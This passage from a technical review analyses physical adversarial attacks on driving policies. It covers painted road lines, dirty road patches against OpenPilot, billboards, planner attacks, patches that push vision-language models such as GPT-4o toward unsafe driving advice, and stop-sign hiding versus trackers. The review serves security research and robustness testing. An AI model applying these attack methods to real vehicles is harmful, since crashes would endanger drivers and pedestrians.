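Lee and colleagues use a hybrid method. The simulator draws the whole scene, a differentiable renderer draws only the attacked object from the same viewpoint, and a mask combines the two images:

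I_adv = (1 − M_adv) · I_sim + M_adv · I_diff

M_adv is 1 on the pixels that show the object and 0 elsewhere. The policy receives a complete image, and the gradient flows back through I_diff to the object's texture. Using the differentiable renderer only for the object also saves time. In *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a step took about 7 seconds, compared with 25 when that renderer drew the whole scene.

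The hybrid method only works well if the two renderers place and light the object the same way. Otherwise, the optimizer improves a texture for an object that looks different in the simulator. Lee and colleagues checked for this by running all their final tests with the simulator's standard renderer.

Phute and colleagues go further by rendering the textured object in Unreal at every step. They compute the loss on that image, then pass the gradient to a matching scene in the differentiable renderer Mitsuba, which converts it into a texture change for the next round. The images therefore have Unreal's lighting, but the gradient is only approximate because it comes from a simpler copy of the scene. The attack cut a model's classification accuracy from 100 to 9.5 percent, but they tested it on models that recognize objects, not on driving or grasping policies. When they optimized the texture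 of a sphere, only the side facing the camera changed much, so a tester who wants an object to work from all sides has to sample views from all sides.

### Losses over many frames

To keep the policy from simply correcting itself, researchers usually add up the loss over a whole sequence of frames:

L_total = Σ_t w_t · L(π(C(s_t, p, τ_t)))

Here t numbers the frames and w_t is the weight of each frame. The pattern p is the same throughout.

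*Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020) points out that the patch has a different size and shape in every frame, so the optimizer can't just add up the gradients pixel by pixel. It first has to trace each gradient back to the part of the pattern that produced it. Sato and colleagues kept the patch in the same place on the road by converting camera frames to a view from above and calculating the number of pixels per metre.

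The states s_t can come from recordings or from the attacked policy itself. Wong and colleagues drove each agent past the chosen location several times and pasted the patch into the saved images. This is simple, but the saved images lack the off-course views that Sato and colleagues had to synthesize. Lee and colleagues ran the robot's policy, trained by reinforcement learning, for ten steps with the current version of the texture and optimized it on the resulting views. Their loss also rewarded movement towards the attacked bottle, partly because a texture that only turned the arm away would soon have left the camera's view.

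The search for a pattern can fail if it maximizes the wrong score. Boloor and colleagues tried three scores for their black road lines, using the driving model trained by imitation. Summing the steering angles understated the effect when the car swerved and then recovered, because the two movements cancelled out. Summing the absolute differences from the steering angles of an undisturbed drive avoids this. On a right turn, 95.2 percent of 600 simulated runs ended in a collision when the search used absolute differences, compared with 9.5 percent for the plain sum and 24.0 percent for the third score, deviation from the path. These rates cover all the patterns each search tried, so they don't show how reliable any single pattern is. However, using absolute differences means the attacker can't control which way the car swerves.

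Errors do more harm at some moments than at others, so some researchers give critical frames more weight. *Tex3D* favors frames in which the scene changes quickly, such as when the robot grasps an object. This raised the failure rate of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, from 82.1 percent with equal weights to 88.1 percent, so most of the attack's strength did not depend on the weighting.

### Gradients or black-box search

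A gradient is most useful when the pattern has many adjustable values. Liu and colleagues' patch has 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 of them, and one backward pass through the network computes how to change all of them. Without gradients, a tester could vary one value at a time, but each step would take 7,500 extra trials. Boloor and colleagues' driving simulations took 20 to 40 seconds each, and at that speed 7,500 trials would take about two to three and a half days. Lee and colleagues used gradients and completed 10,000 steps in about five hours on one graphics card.

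Black-box search needs only the outcome of each trial. Boloor and colleagues used it because they had to run the simulator to learn what a line on the road did to the car. They described each pattern with a few numbers, such as the position and angle of a line. Even so, trying every combination on a coarse grid soon became impractical, since one line took about 375 runs and two independent lines took 12,960. At 20 to 40 seconds per run, the two-line grid would take three to six days on one simulator, although Boloor and colleagues give 45 days.

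They turned to Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next trial. It fits a statistical model that predicts a score for every untried pattern δ, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tests the pattern with the highest expected improvement:

u(δ) = E[max(0, f(δ) − y_max)]

where f(δ) is the unknown score and y_max is the best score found so far. A pattern can rank highly because the model predicts a good score or because the prediction is very uncertain. Boloor and colleagues made 400 random trials to give the model a start, then 600 guided ones. On left turns, right turns and straight roads, this found more successful patterns in 1,000 runs than random search or a grid did.

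Gradients work better when the tester has the policy's weights and wants to optimize a detailed pattern. Black-box search is better when there are only a few shape parameters to optimize, or when the tester can't see inside the policy. It also works with conventional control code and with outcomes that have no useful gradient, such as whether the car crashed. The steering controller in the 2020 lane-keeping study was not differentiable, so the study had to replace it with a simpler objective that measured how far the patch bent the planned path. A black-box search could have scored the car's actual movement.

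Searching over every cell of a patch is possible without gradients but takes many trials. Restricting the search to patterns made of a few lines makes it practical. If that search finds no successful attack, though, the tester has learned only about lines of that kind, and the policy may still fail on a textured patch.

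## Road markings, billboards and patches against driving policies

Researchers have attacked driving policies with paint on the road, signs beside it and patches on the vehicle ahead. Some measured wrong steering angles, some dangerous planned paths and some crashes in a simulator, so their success rates can't be compared directly. The experiments from 2018 to 2021 are dated because they targeted small steering networks and early lane-keeping software. In 2025 and 2026, researchers attacked planners that choose among a fixed set of possible paths, and driving models that describe the scene in words.

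### Black lines on the road

In 2019, Boloor and colleagues attacked two driving policies supplied with the CARLA simulator. They mainly studied one that had learned by imitating human drivers, which used the camera image, the car's speed and a route command such as "turn left" to set the steering, throttle and brake. The other had learned by reinforcement learning. The attacker could paint black lines at any position and angle within a square as wide as the road. The researchers chose stretches of road where the policies made hardly any mistakes without the lines. They then recorded where the car went and measured traffic violations and collisions.

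The table shows the imitation-trained policy's results over 600 runs on each kind of road, with the search score that worked best. The percentages overlap because a car can cross the opposite lane before it leaves the road.

| Road | Entered the opposite lane | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight | 77.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Right turn | 100 | 99.2 | 95.2 |

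Turns were easier to attack than straight roads when entering the wrong lane counted as a successful attack. On straight roads, the policy could often steer back. When only collisions counted, left turns were safer than right turns or straight roads.

In the first version of their study, Boloor and colleagues investigated why right turns were so vulnerable by tracing the 200 strongest activations in the fifth of the network's eight convolutional layers back to the pixels that caused them. On a normal right turn, these pixels lay mainly along the double yellow line, and the network steered right (+0.58). With two black lines on the road, the pixels lay on the black lines, and the network steered left (−0.18). On a normal left turn, they lay on the curb, and the network also steered left (−0.24). The researchers concluded that the network had mistaken the painted lines for a curb and steered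 away from it.

This explanation also fits the table. In right-hand traffic, a push to the left during a right turn sends the car across the opposite lane and off the outside of the bend, whereas during a left turn it only makes the car cut the corner. But the researchers examined one frame per case, and strong activations don't prove that the network used those pixels to choose the steering angle. A better test would make the lines look less like a curb and check whether the attack weakens. The double lines that worked best on right turns provide some evidence of this kind, since they all lay within a narrow range of angles, 90 to 115 degrees.

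Boloor and colleagues also tried to make the car take a different exit at a three-way junction. They recorded how the policy steered when given the command for the attacker's route, then restored the original command and searched for lines that reproduced that steering. An attack counted as a success only if the car took the attacker's route without a violation. The success rate was 25.9 percent for going straight instead of right and 23.7 percent for straight instead of left. It was about 14 percent for each of the two attacks that made the car turn right, 1.4 percent for left instead of right, and zero for left instead of straight. Redirecting the car was therefore much harder than making it crash on a right turn.

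### The dirty road patch

In work published in 2020 and 2021, Sato and colleagues attacked OpenPilot with a patch disguised as a road repair. OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many ordinary cars. It uses conventional control code to steer, so it isn't an end-to-end policy. The patch looked like asphalt with pale dirt on it. The optimizer could only add grey stains darker than the lane markings, and it had to redraw any real lane line that the patch covered.

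The researchers took 40 ten-second recordings of human driving, half from highways and half from local roads, and attacked each one twice, once to steer the car left and once to steer it right. They pasted a patch 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long into the recordings and calculated the car's path from the steering commands. A car had to drift 0.285 metres sideways to leave its lane on local roads, and more than twice as far on highways. The least visible patches succeeded in 97.5 percent of the 80 scenarios, and the two more visible versions succeeded in all of them. The car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average, which is well below a driver's average reaction time.

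All three attacks worked much better at a length of 36 metres than at 12. The dirty patch succeeded in every scenario at 36 metres and in 66.25 percent at 12. The best straight white line in the same area succeeded in 53.75 percent at 36 metres and 2.5 percent at 12. A patch optimized with EOT over random views of a single frame succeeded in 50 percent at 36 metres and none at 12. The dirty patch's advantage over the EOT patch at 12 metres is good evidence that predicting the car's changing position helped the attack. Neither comparison used a random dirt pattern of the same size, so they do not show how much damage such a pattern would do.

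Even for the most visible patch, fewer than 25 percent of the 100 people surveyed said they would take over before it took effect. This supports the idea that the disguise would fool drivers, although people may be more or less alert when judging images than when in a moving car.

The researchers tested the physical side in three separate experiments:

- **Printed patch.** They printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and placed OpenPilot's own camera in front of them on a tripod. The system asked for 24.5 degrees of steering to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had calculated, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. The effect held under 12 lighting levels, from sunset to an overcast midday.
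- **Simulated crash.** In the driving simulator LGSVL, a car running OpenPilot hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions.
- **Real car.** They drove a Toyota Camry at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes beside the lane and fed the false lane lines directly into the software. The car hit the boxes in every attacked run and in none of the ten normal ones.

The Camry's other safety systems did not help. The lane departure warning relied on the same false lane lines and did not activate. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten attacked runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes never engaged.

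No experiment put a full-size printed patch in front of a moving car. The researchers say this was because they had no private test site and OpenPilot would not engage on the Camry below 28 mph. The three experiments also used different attacks. The printed patch represented a patch only 12 metres long, a length that worked in two-thirds of the recorded scenarios, while the simulated patch was 70 metres long. The printed test shows that the pattern survives printing and photography, and the Camry test shows that false lane lines can cause a collision, but we still don't know how often a real patch would keep the lane lines false for long enough to cause one.

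The attack also depended on knowing the target model. Patches optimized on one version of OpenPilot's lane detector worked on other versions 63 percent of the time on average.

### Billboards

A billboard attack does not alter the road surface, but the billboard is off to one side and moves quickly across the camera's view. DeepBillboard (Zhou et al., 2018) attacked steering networks trained on recorded human driving. The test was open-loop, so no car actually left its path, but by the study's formula the largest average steering error would put a car travelling at 40 mph about 1.6 metres off course before the next steering decision.

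*PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to generate the picture on the sign. Buddareddygari and colleagues describe the generator as taking a short video clip and producing a single pattern meant to work throughout the drive. The aim was to push the car's actions as far as possible from normal, so the attacker did not choose where the car would end up.

In *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) gave the attacker more control by using a screen as the billboard. A camera on the billboard estimates the approaching car's position, and the screen changes its picture as the car moves, to steer the car along a path the attacker chose. The researchers tested this in CARLA on an end-to-end driving network whose steering moved the simulated car. The attack is much stronger than a printed sign because it doesn't need one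 picture that works from every position, so its success is little evidence of what a poster could do.

### Steering a racing agent to a chosen place

In 2021, Buddareddygari and colleagues wanted the same kind of control, but with a fixed pattern. They targeted a policy trained by reinforcement learning to play the top-down racing game CarRacing. The policy received the last four greyscale frames and controlled the steering, accelerator and brake.

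The attacker first chooses a target image, such as one of the car off the track on the right. To train the model that predicts each next view, the researchers added random noise to the policy's actions, because a car under attack visits places that a well-driven car never sees. One network compressed each frame into a short code, and a second predicted the next code from the current code and the action. Using gradients computed back through both networks, the optimizer looks for the pattern that minimizes

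Σ_t ‖o_t − o_target‖²

where o_t is the predicted view at step t without the pattern drawn in, and o_target is the target image. The sum runs over 25 steps, so the score is best if the car reaches the target early and stays there.

The researchers placed a 25-by-30-pixel rectangle beside the track in three situations and compared the optimized pattern with random ones. Action error is the mean squared difference from the policy's normal actions.

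| Situation | Action error, random | Action error, optimized | Change in reward, random | Change in reward, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0% | −17.7% |
| Left turn | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0% | −32.3% |
| Right turn | 0.046 | 0.062 | −10.7% | −32.2% |

On the right turn, the optimized pattern changed the actions slightly less than a random pattern did on the straight. Yet the optimized pattern reduced the car's reward by almost a third, while the random pattern did not reduce it. The direction and timing of the errors evidently mattered more than their average size.

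In all three situations, the car reached roughly the chosen place but not the chosen heading. On the straight, for instance, the target image showed the car completely off the track, but the attacked car ended up only partly off it. The researchers give no targeted success rate over many starting positions, so the result shows that such patterns exist but not how reliably they work.

The pattern also had to be conspicuous. When each pixel could change by at most a tenth of the brightness range, the action error on the straight was 0.064, the same as for a random pattern at full contrast. It rose to 0.107 only when pixels could change by half the range. Because the game shows the track from above, the pattern doesn't shrink and flatten with distance as it would in front of a car's camera.

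### Planners that choose from a list of paths

Many current driving policies plan a path for the next few seconds instead of outputting a steering angle. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such policies: DiffusionDrive and three versions of a planner called GTRS. All four learned from recorded driving. Two of the GTRS versions, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, also learned to predict whether a path would lead to a collision or leave the road.

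Each planner starts with a fixed list of candidate paths, from 20 for DiffusionDrive to 16,384 for GTRS-Dense. DiffusionDrive also refines its candidates before choosing. A network scores every candidate based on the camera images, and the planner follows the one with the highest score. Suppose a safe path scores 2.0 and a path into the next lane scores 1.9. An attacker who shifts the difference by slightly more than 0.1 replaces the entire safe path with the one into the next lane. None of the four planners checks the chosen path against fixed safety rules, although some driving agents have such rules and can use them to overrule a manipulated prediction.

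Choosing the highest score gives the attacker no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the winner the same. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore optimized a weighted average of all the paths:

τ̂ = Σ_v softmax(β · ℓ)_v · τ_v

Here τ_v is candidate path v, ℓ is the list of scores, and a larger β gives more weight to the leading candidates. The loss rewarded paths that went straight ahead at speed, swung to the side or braked abruptly. The tests went back to the planner's normal way of choosing a path.

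The experiments measured planned paths in NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The planner sees one set of camera images and outputs one path, and NAVSIM simulates a car following that path among traffic from the recording. The planner never sees the result of its first mistake, so it can't correct it. A "collision" here means that the planned path would have led to one if followed without correction.

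The strongest attack changed the input tensor directly. It altered each pixel of the front camera image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels and computed a new perturbation for every scene. The other attack pasted a patch onto the image of the nearest suitable vehicle 5 to 10 metres away. The patch covered half the width and half the height of the box around that vehicle. The table gives the fall in NAVSIM's overall score and the percentage of scenes with a collision.

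| Planner | Score drop, tensor attack | Score drop, patch | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 60.0% | 13.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 80.1% | 2.9% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 72.9% | 7.4% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 39.8% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

GTRS-Dense lost 39.8 percent of its score to the tensor attack but only 3.3 percent to the patch. The first figure alone greatly overstates what an attacker could do with a printed patch. The second can also mislead, because the patch quadrupled the collision rate, from 0.69 to 2.90 percent. Collisions were so rare to begin with that this increase hardly changed the overall score.

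The patch has to work in many scenes, whereas the tensor attack gets a new perturbation for each one, but this explains only part of the gap. In a separate test, the researchers reused one perturbation of the whole front camera image in every frame, and GTRS-Dense still lost 28 percent of its score, compared with 47 percent when they computed a new one for each frame. This test used a different selection of drives from the patch test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, confining the attack to a small area appears to weaken it at least as much as having to reuse the same perturbation.

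Two details of the patch test favour the attacker. The researchers optimized a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it on scenes from the same drive, so the results don't show how it would perform on a new road. They also pasted the patch in digitally, without applying the scene's lighting to it. Results from a single drive can also be far from typical. In one drive that the researchers present separately, the patch cut GTRS-Dense's score by 26 percent and raised its collision rate from 8.3 to 33.3 percent, which is consistent with an increase from one collision to four in only 12 scenes.

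The study's attack success rate is a poor measure of a patch's effect because it counts any drop in the score, however small. By that measure, random patches succeeded 42 to 55 percent of the time. Against GTRS-Aug, the random patch succeeded 48 percent of the time and the optimized patch 51 percent, but the collision rates in the table show a clear difference between the two.

The choice of loss also affected the results. With the same limit on pixel changes, an earlier attack that maximized the planner's training loss cut DiffusionDrive's score by 34 percent, compared with 60 percent for the newer attack aimed at unsafe paths. A manufacturer that tested only the earlier attack would overestimate its planner's safety. In a smaller test on GTRS-Dense, removing the term for abrupt braking from the newer attack's loss raised the collision rate from 49 to 57 percent, presumably because a car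 that brakes is less likely to run into the vehicle ahead.

An attacker without the policy's weights would do much worse. Whole-image perturbations had almost no effect when transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, which use different image networks and resolutions.

### Driving models that use language

Some driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, to describe the scene and recommend an action. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia et al., 2025) attacks general-purpose models of this kind without using their weights. It optimizes each patch on other image networks so that the patched driving scene produces internal features similar to those of a target picture, such as one of a stop sign. The method uses GPT-4o to suggest plausible places in the scene to attach a patch, and the optimizer then adjusts the patch's shape.

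The test used 992 still images from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, and excluded images that already contained a stop sign. The attack succeeded on 40.3 percent of the images with GPT-4o, 26.1 percent with GPT-4.1 and 14.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Two earlier patch methods stayed below 9 percent on every model. The improvement over the strongest competing method, FOA-Attack, was modest, since FOA-Attack reached 34.3 percent on GPT-4o and 13.4 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.

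These rates describe what a model wrote about a single image. Each image had its own patch, with its own position and shape, whereas a real car's camera would record the same patch in many frames. Guo and colleagues left out models built for driving because they considered such models too narrow to be representative. Their results are good evidence that a patch can mislead a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have, but they don't show how a car would behave.

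Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. Their attacker could send images to a model and read its answers. The optimizer tried small random changes to the patch and adjusted it towards those that made the answer more similar to a target sentence, such as one telling the driver to accelerate because the road is clear. They report about 6,000 queries per patch, but they also say they averaged each candidate over five random changes of position and lighting, which would take about 30,000 queries if each version needed its own answer.

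The experiments use two scenes in CARLA. In the first, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, with a one-metre-square patch on a bus shelter. In the second, a car drives along a highway at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a two-metre-wide billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier. Without the attack, the models recommended the unsafe action in 3.8 to 6.3 percent of frames overall.

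| Model | Unsafe action, crossing | Unsafe action, highway | Mentioned pedestrian, without and with patch | Mentioned barrier, without and with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1 | 79.2 | 92.3 → 21.2 | 88.5 → 47.9 |
| OmniDrive | 71.8 | 75.6 | 89.7 → 34.8 | 91.2 → 58.3 |
| LeapVAD | 68.4 | 81.7 | 94.6 → 48.2 | 87.4 → 52.1 |

The models often failed to mention the danger, but that can't explain every unsafe recommendation. On the highway, LeapVAD mentioned the barrier in 52.1 percent of frames and recommended turning right in 81.7 percent. The two percentages add up to 133.8, so it did both in at least 33.8 percent of frames. That minimum may be too high, because the researchers counted mentions by searching for words such as "barrier" and "wall", which would also count an answer stating that there was no barrier.

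The effect is surprisingly large for a patch that fills so little of the image. On the bus shelter, the patch takes up 5 to 7 percent of the image width at the point where the car has to decide whether to brake. Dolphins receives images 336 pixels wide, so the patch is only about 17 to 24 pixels across if the whole camera image is scaled down to that size. Fernandez and colleagues report no test with an ordinary advertisement in the same place, which would be an important control. It is also unclear how the frame counts fit the viewing distance. They used 8 to 12 frames per run, half a second apart, starting when the patch came into view. At 85 km/h, 12 frames span about 130 metres of road, but the billboard became visible at only about 80 metres.

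The study calls its experiments closed-loop, but its success rate counts the model's recommendations, and it reports no collision rate. If a model recommends accelerating towards a pedestrian for three seconds, a car that follows the recommendation will probably hit someone. The study did not measure whether the car would follow it, which depends on the software between the model and the brakes.

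## When a wrong model output does and does not make a car crash

Several pieces of software usually sit between a driving model's output and a car's brakes. In a modular system, a detector finds objects in each camera frame, a tracker links the detections over time, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. An end-to-end policy replaces some of these stages, but the car may still have a controller, as well as fixed rules that can override the policy. An error can disappear or grow at any stage. For example, OpenPilot's steering limit made a single wrong frame harmless, but the dirty road patch still succeeded because errors built up across frames.

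### Hiding a stop sign from the tracker

A tracker starts to follow an object after the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, and drops it after R consecutive misses. Suppose H is 4, R is 6, and an attack hides a stop sign in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. The chance that it hides the sign in a given run of six frames is p⁶, which is 1.6 percent for p = 0.5 and 53 percent for p = 0.9. An attack that works half the time will therefore rarely make the tracker drop a sign it is already following. If the tracker isn't yet following the sign, the same design helps the attacker, because at p = 0.5 the detector finds the sign in all four frames of a given run only 6 percent of the time.

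Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published stop-sign attacks on a complete driving system. They printed the attacked signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each detector missed them at each distance. They then randomly deleted sign detections at the measured rates in a simulator, where a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and conventional controllers drove the car. They tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting. The car never crossed the stop line, although one attack, RP2, had hidden its sign from the detector YOLOv2 in 71 percent of frames, averaged over nine distance bands.

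That 71 percent was misleading even as a measure of the detector. YOLOv2 could not detect an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres, and the same average for the unaltered sign is 66 percent. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

The distance at which an attack works also matters. The table shows the percentage of frames in which a newer detector, YOLOv5, missed the sign.

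| Distance (m) | Unaltered sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 15–20 | 0 | 0.3 | 47.2 |
| 20–25 | 1.3 | 11.8 | 93.4 |
| 25–30 | 10.6 | 51.6 | 99.7 |
| 30–35 | 47.7 | 96.1 | 100 |

A car braking at a constant rate a needs v² / (2a) metres to stop from speed v. At 35 mph and 6 m/s², that is about 20 metres. The original attack worked best beyond 30 metres, where the car still had more than enough room to stop. At 20 to 25 metres the detector found the sign in 88 percent of frames, so the tracker was already tracking it before the car needed to brake.

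Wang and colleagues changed which sign sizes are sampled when such attacks are optimized. Earlier attackers sampled the sign's size in the image uniformly. The sign's width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car approaching at constant speed records a number of frames at each size proportional to 1/s², and most frames show a small sign. Wang and colleagues sampled sizes in that proportion. They also limited the samples to sizes that appear between the farthest distance at which the detector recognizes an ordinary sign and the distance at which the car must brake.

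The researchers compared six combinations of attack, detector and speed in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. The new size distribution and the restricted range together raised violations from zero to an average of 72 percent, compared with 20 percent for the size distribution alone and 28 percent for the range alone. At 35 mph, the car ran the redesigned YOLOv5 sign every time. At 25 mph, it needed only about 10 metres to stop, and the detector still found the sign in 96 percent of frames between 10 and 15 metres. The car stopped in all ten runs at that speed. When the researchers added a smoothness penalty to the optimization, it ran the sign in one of ten runs.

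The original attacks' violation rate of zero depends on the car's settings. When the researchers limited braking to a gentler 3.4 m/s², violations occurred in 20 percent of runs under the original YOLOv5 attack with Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50 percent with those of Autoware, another driving system. They report no runs with an unaltered sign at these settings, so the attack may not have caused all of those violations. Deleting detections at random may also understate the danger. Consecutive frames look alike, so real misses probably come in clusters, and a tracker drops an object when misses are clustered.

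The result also does not extend to every kind of object. An earlier T-shirt pattern that hides the wearer from a detector led to collisions with the pedestrian in 47 percent of simulated runs, and the redesign raised this to 82 percent. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes.

Some production cars remember signs for much longer than a tracker does. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed a sign to four commercial car models for one to three seconds, then hid it. Three of the models still remembered it a minute later and forgot it only after driving past its position. Such memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier, because an attacker must hide a real sign at every moment when the car could register it but needs the car to register a fake one only once. With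 ten such moments and an independent 50 percent chance of success at each, hiding would work 0.1 percent of the time and the fake sign 99.9 percent.

In the hiding tests on these cars, only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, source model, car and sign type succeeded. Memory can't fully explain the failures, because every attack failed on the one car without it, and both successes were against a car that had it. Many of the attacks probably failed because their patterns, which were optimized on other models, transferred poorly. The researchers drove at 5 mph and judged success by the sign display inside the car, so the tests do not show whether a car would have braked.

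### GPS rules and steering controllers

Wong and colleagues attacked three complete agents from the CARLA leaderboard, including the code around each model. NEAT and TCP learned by imitation, and TCP's teacher was a policy trained by reinforcement learning (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022, *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*). Rails learned by reinforcement learning with a model of the environment, then by distillation, in which one policy learns to copy another. The attacker had the weights of each agent's camera model but could not change the code or the GPS readings, and optimized the attack without accounting for the controllers or rules.

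A single patch on a straight road stopped all three agents, so none completed its route. Three repeats against TCP gave the same result. The stop depended on the patch's particular pattern, since the car drove past both a patch of random noise and a patch optimized without allowing for the simulator's lighting.

The steering attacks used two larger patches at a time and were meant to send TCP and NEAT into the oncoming lane on a straight road, or make them miss a right turn. The patches changed the aim angle, the direction that the agent calculates from its predicted waypoints, but both cars stayed in their lanes. If the aim angle differs too much from the direction of the next GPS point on the route, each agent ignores its waypoints and steers towards that point.

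To check that this rule was responsible, Wong and colleagues switched it off in TCP, and the patches then caused a lane violation. They also bypassed the model and fed in a constant false left turn, and the car still kept to its lane with the rules on. These tests are good evidence that the rule protected TCP, but the researchers describe no drive with the rules off and no patch present. Without that control, we can't tell how well TCP keeps its lane with only the camera model.

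NEAT still turned right with its rules off and the patch in place. The researchers think that its PID controller was the likely reason. A PID controller calculates the steering from the aim error e, the difference between the car's heading and the direction it should take:

steering = K_p · e + K_i · ∫ e dt + K_d · de/dt

Wu and colleagues list steering gains of K_p = 0.75, K_i = 0.75 and K_d = 0.3, taken from NEAT. The K_p term responds to a wrong aim immediately. The K_i term adds up the error over time, so it barely reacts to a brief disturbance but grows if the error lasts. The formula treats false and true aims the same way. When the researchers switched off NEAT's rules and fed in a constant false angle, the controller followed it and the car left its lane. The patch probably changed NEAT's path too little or too briefly, so the patch's failure is weak evidence that PID control protects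 against steering attacks.

Stopping a car may be easier because the GPS rule corrects only its direction. The way TCP combines commands could also contribute. One branch plans a path, and another predicts steering and braking directly. According to Wu and colleagues, the leaderboard version averages the two steering commands on straight roads but applies the stronger of the two braking commands. If a patch makes one branch command full braking, the car brakes fully, but a false steering command of 0.4 from one branch becomes 0.2 if the other stays at zero. Wong and colleagues did not test this explanation. Some other agents creep forward after a long stop if nothing is in the way, and that behavior could undo a stopping attack.

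The researchers concluded from their analysis of the leaderboard routes that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 percent of locations in Town 2, the simulated town they used. An attack might work in up to 70 percent of locations, but they tried only two. They also made the patches emit fixed colours, because the simulator's daylight had washed out their colours. A printed patch would look different in sun and shadow, so the stopping results may be too favourable to the attacker.

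The steering results may be too favourable to the defender. An attacker who knew the rule's threshold could look for a path that drifts out of the lane without triggering it. The study reports no steering attack on Rails, which would have been an especially useful comparison because Rails takes no GPS route points and outputs commands directly. All three agents date from 2021 or 2022. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that closed-loop attacks on the planned paths of two newer driving models, Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, succeeded in 72 and 48 percent of cases, so feedback alone does not prevent such attacks.

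The GPS rule also assumes that the position is correct. An attacker who spoofs the satellite signal could make the rule steer the car the wrong way. Accurate route points help a policy stay on its route, but they can also cause errors. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) compared two versions of a policy trained by imitation. One received route points about 30 metres apart, and the other received only commands such as "turn right". The version with route points never strayed from its route, while the other did so 0.86 times per kilometre. When the researchers forced cars out of their lanes, the policies steered towards the nearest route point. This corrected the error if the point was close, but if the point lay beyond a bend, the car could cut the corner. TCP drove into the opposing lane this way without any attack.

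### Lane accuracy and lane departure

In lane detection, a model's score can be compared directly with what the car does. The usual accuracy score is the share of sampled points on a detected lane line that lie within 20 pixels of the true line. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) calculated this score for four models under attack. They then connected each model to OpenPilot's steering code and simulated 40 attacks on highway drives. An attack succeeded if it pushed the car more than 0.735 metres in the chosen direction within 2.5 seconds, which is the highway threshold from the dirty road study.

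The table gives percentages for an attack that draws one extra line on the road. The column for departures without an attack shows how often the simulated car strayed 0.735 metres from the human driver's path.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, drawn line | Departures, no attack | Departures, drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94 | 78 | 20 | 90 |
| SCNN | 89 | 72 | 30 | 58 |
| UltraFast | 87 | 58 | 25 | 83 |
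| PolyLaneNet | 72 | 68 | 5 | 30 |

LaneATT was the most accurate model under attack, but cars using it left their lane most often. This can happen because a detected line that runs parallel to the real one but 25 pixels away counts as completely wrong, even though the car may still drive straight. A line that bends slightly near the car can stay within 20 pixels of the real one, and so count as correct, but still make the car steer. Sato and Chen describe the two rankings as opposite, which is too strong, since UltraFast did badly on both. PolyLaneNet tends to predict straight lines, which is an advantage on highways but might not be on winding roads.

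The accuracy scores and the simulated drives came from different datasets, which could have caused part of the reversal. Sato and Chen (2022) avoided this problem in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* by measuring both on the same 100 highway clips, with dirty road patches as the attack. This time LaneATT was worst on both measures, with 51 percent accuracy and an average maximum deviation of 0.72 metres. The mismatch remained among the other models. SCNN had the best accuracy, 68 percent, but deviated by 0.48 metres, while PolyLaneNet had 59 percent accuracy and deviated by only 0.38 metres. Within each model, the correlation between accuracy and deviation across clips was between −0.27 and 0.08. It would be strongly negative if accuracy were a useful predictor of deviation.

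The researchers also tried a measure of driving that takes less computation. It steers the simulated car by the lane lines detected in one frame, then by the true lane centre for the next few frames, and records how far the car strays. When the car was under attack, this measure's correlation with deviation in the full simulation was 0.93 to 0.97. But they calculated it on images from the attacked car's path, so they had to simulate the drive first. A tester who uses only recordings of normal driving should not expect such close agreement.

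### Separating model failure from vehicle failure

A tester who has only a crash count can't tell which part of the system failed. The following steps help to find out.

1. For the harmful outcome being tested, such as crossing a stop line or leaving the lane, calculate the distance or time within which the attack has to work at each test speed.
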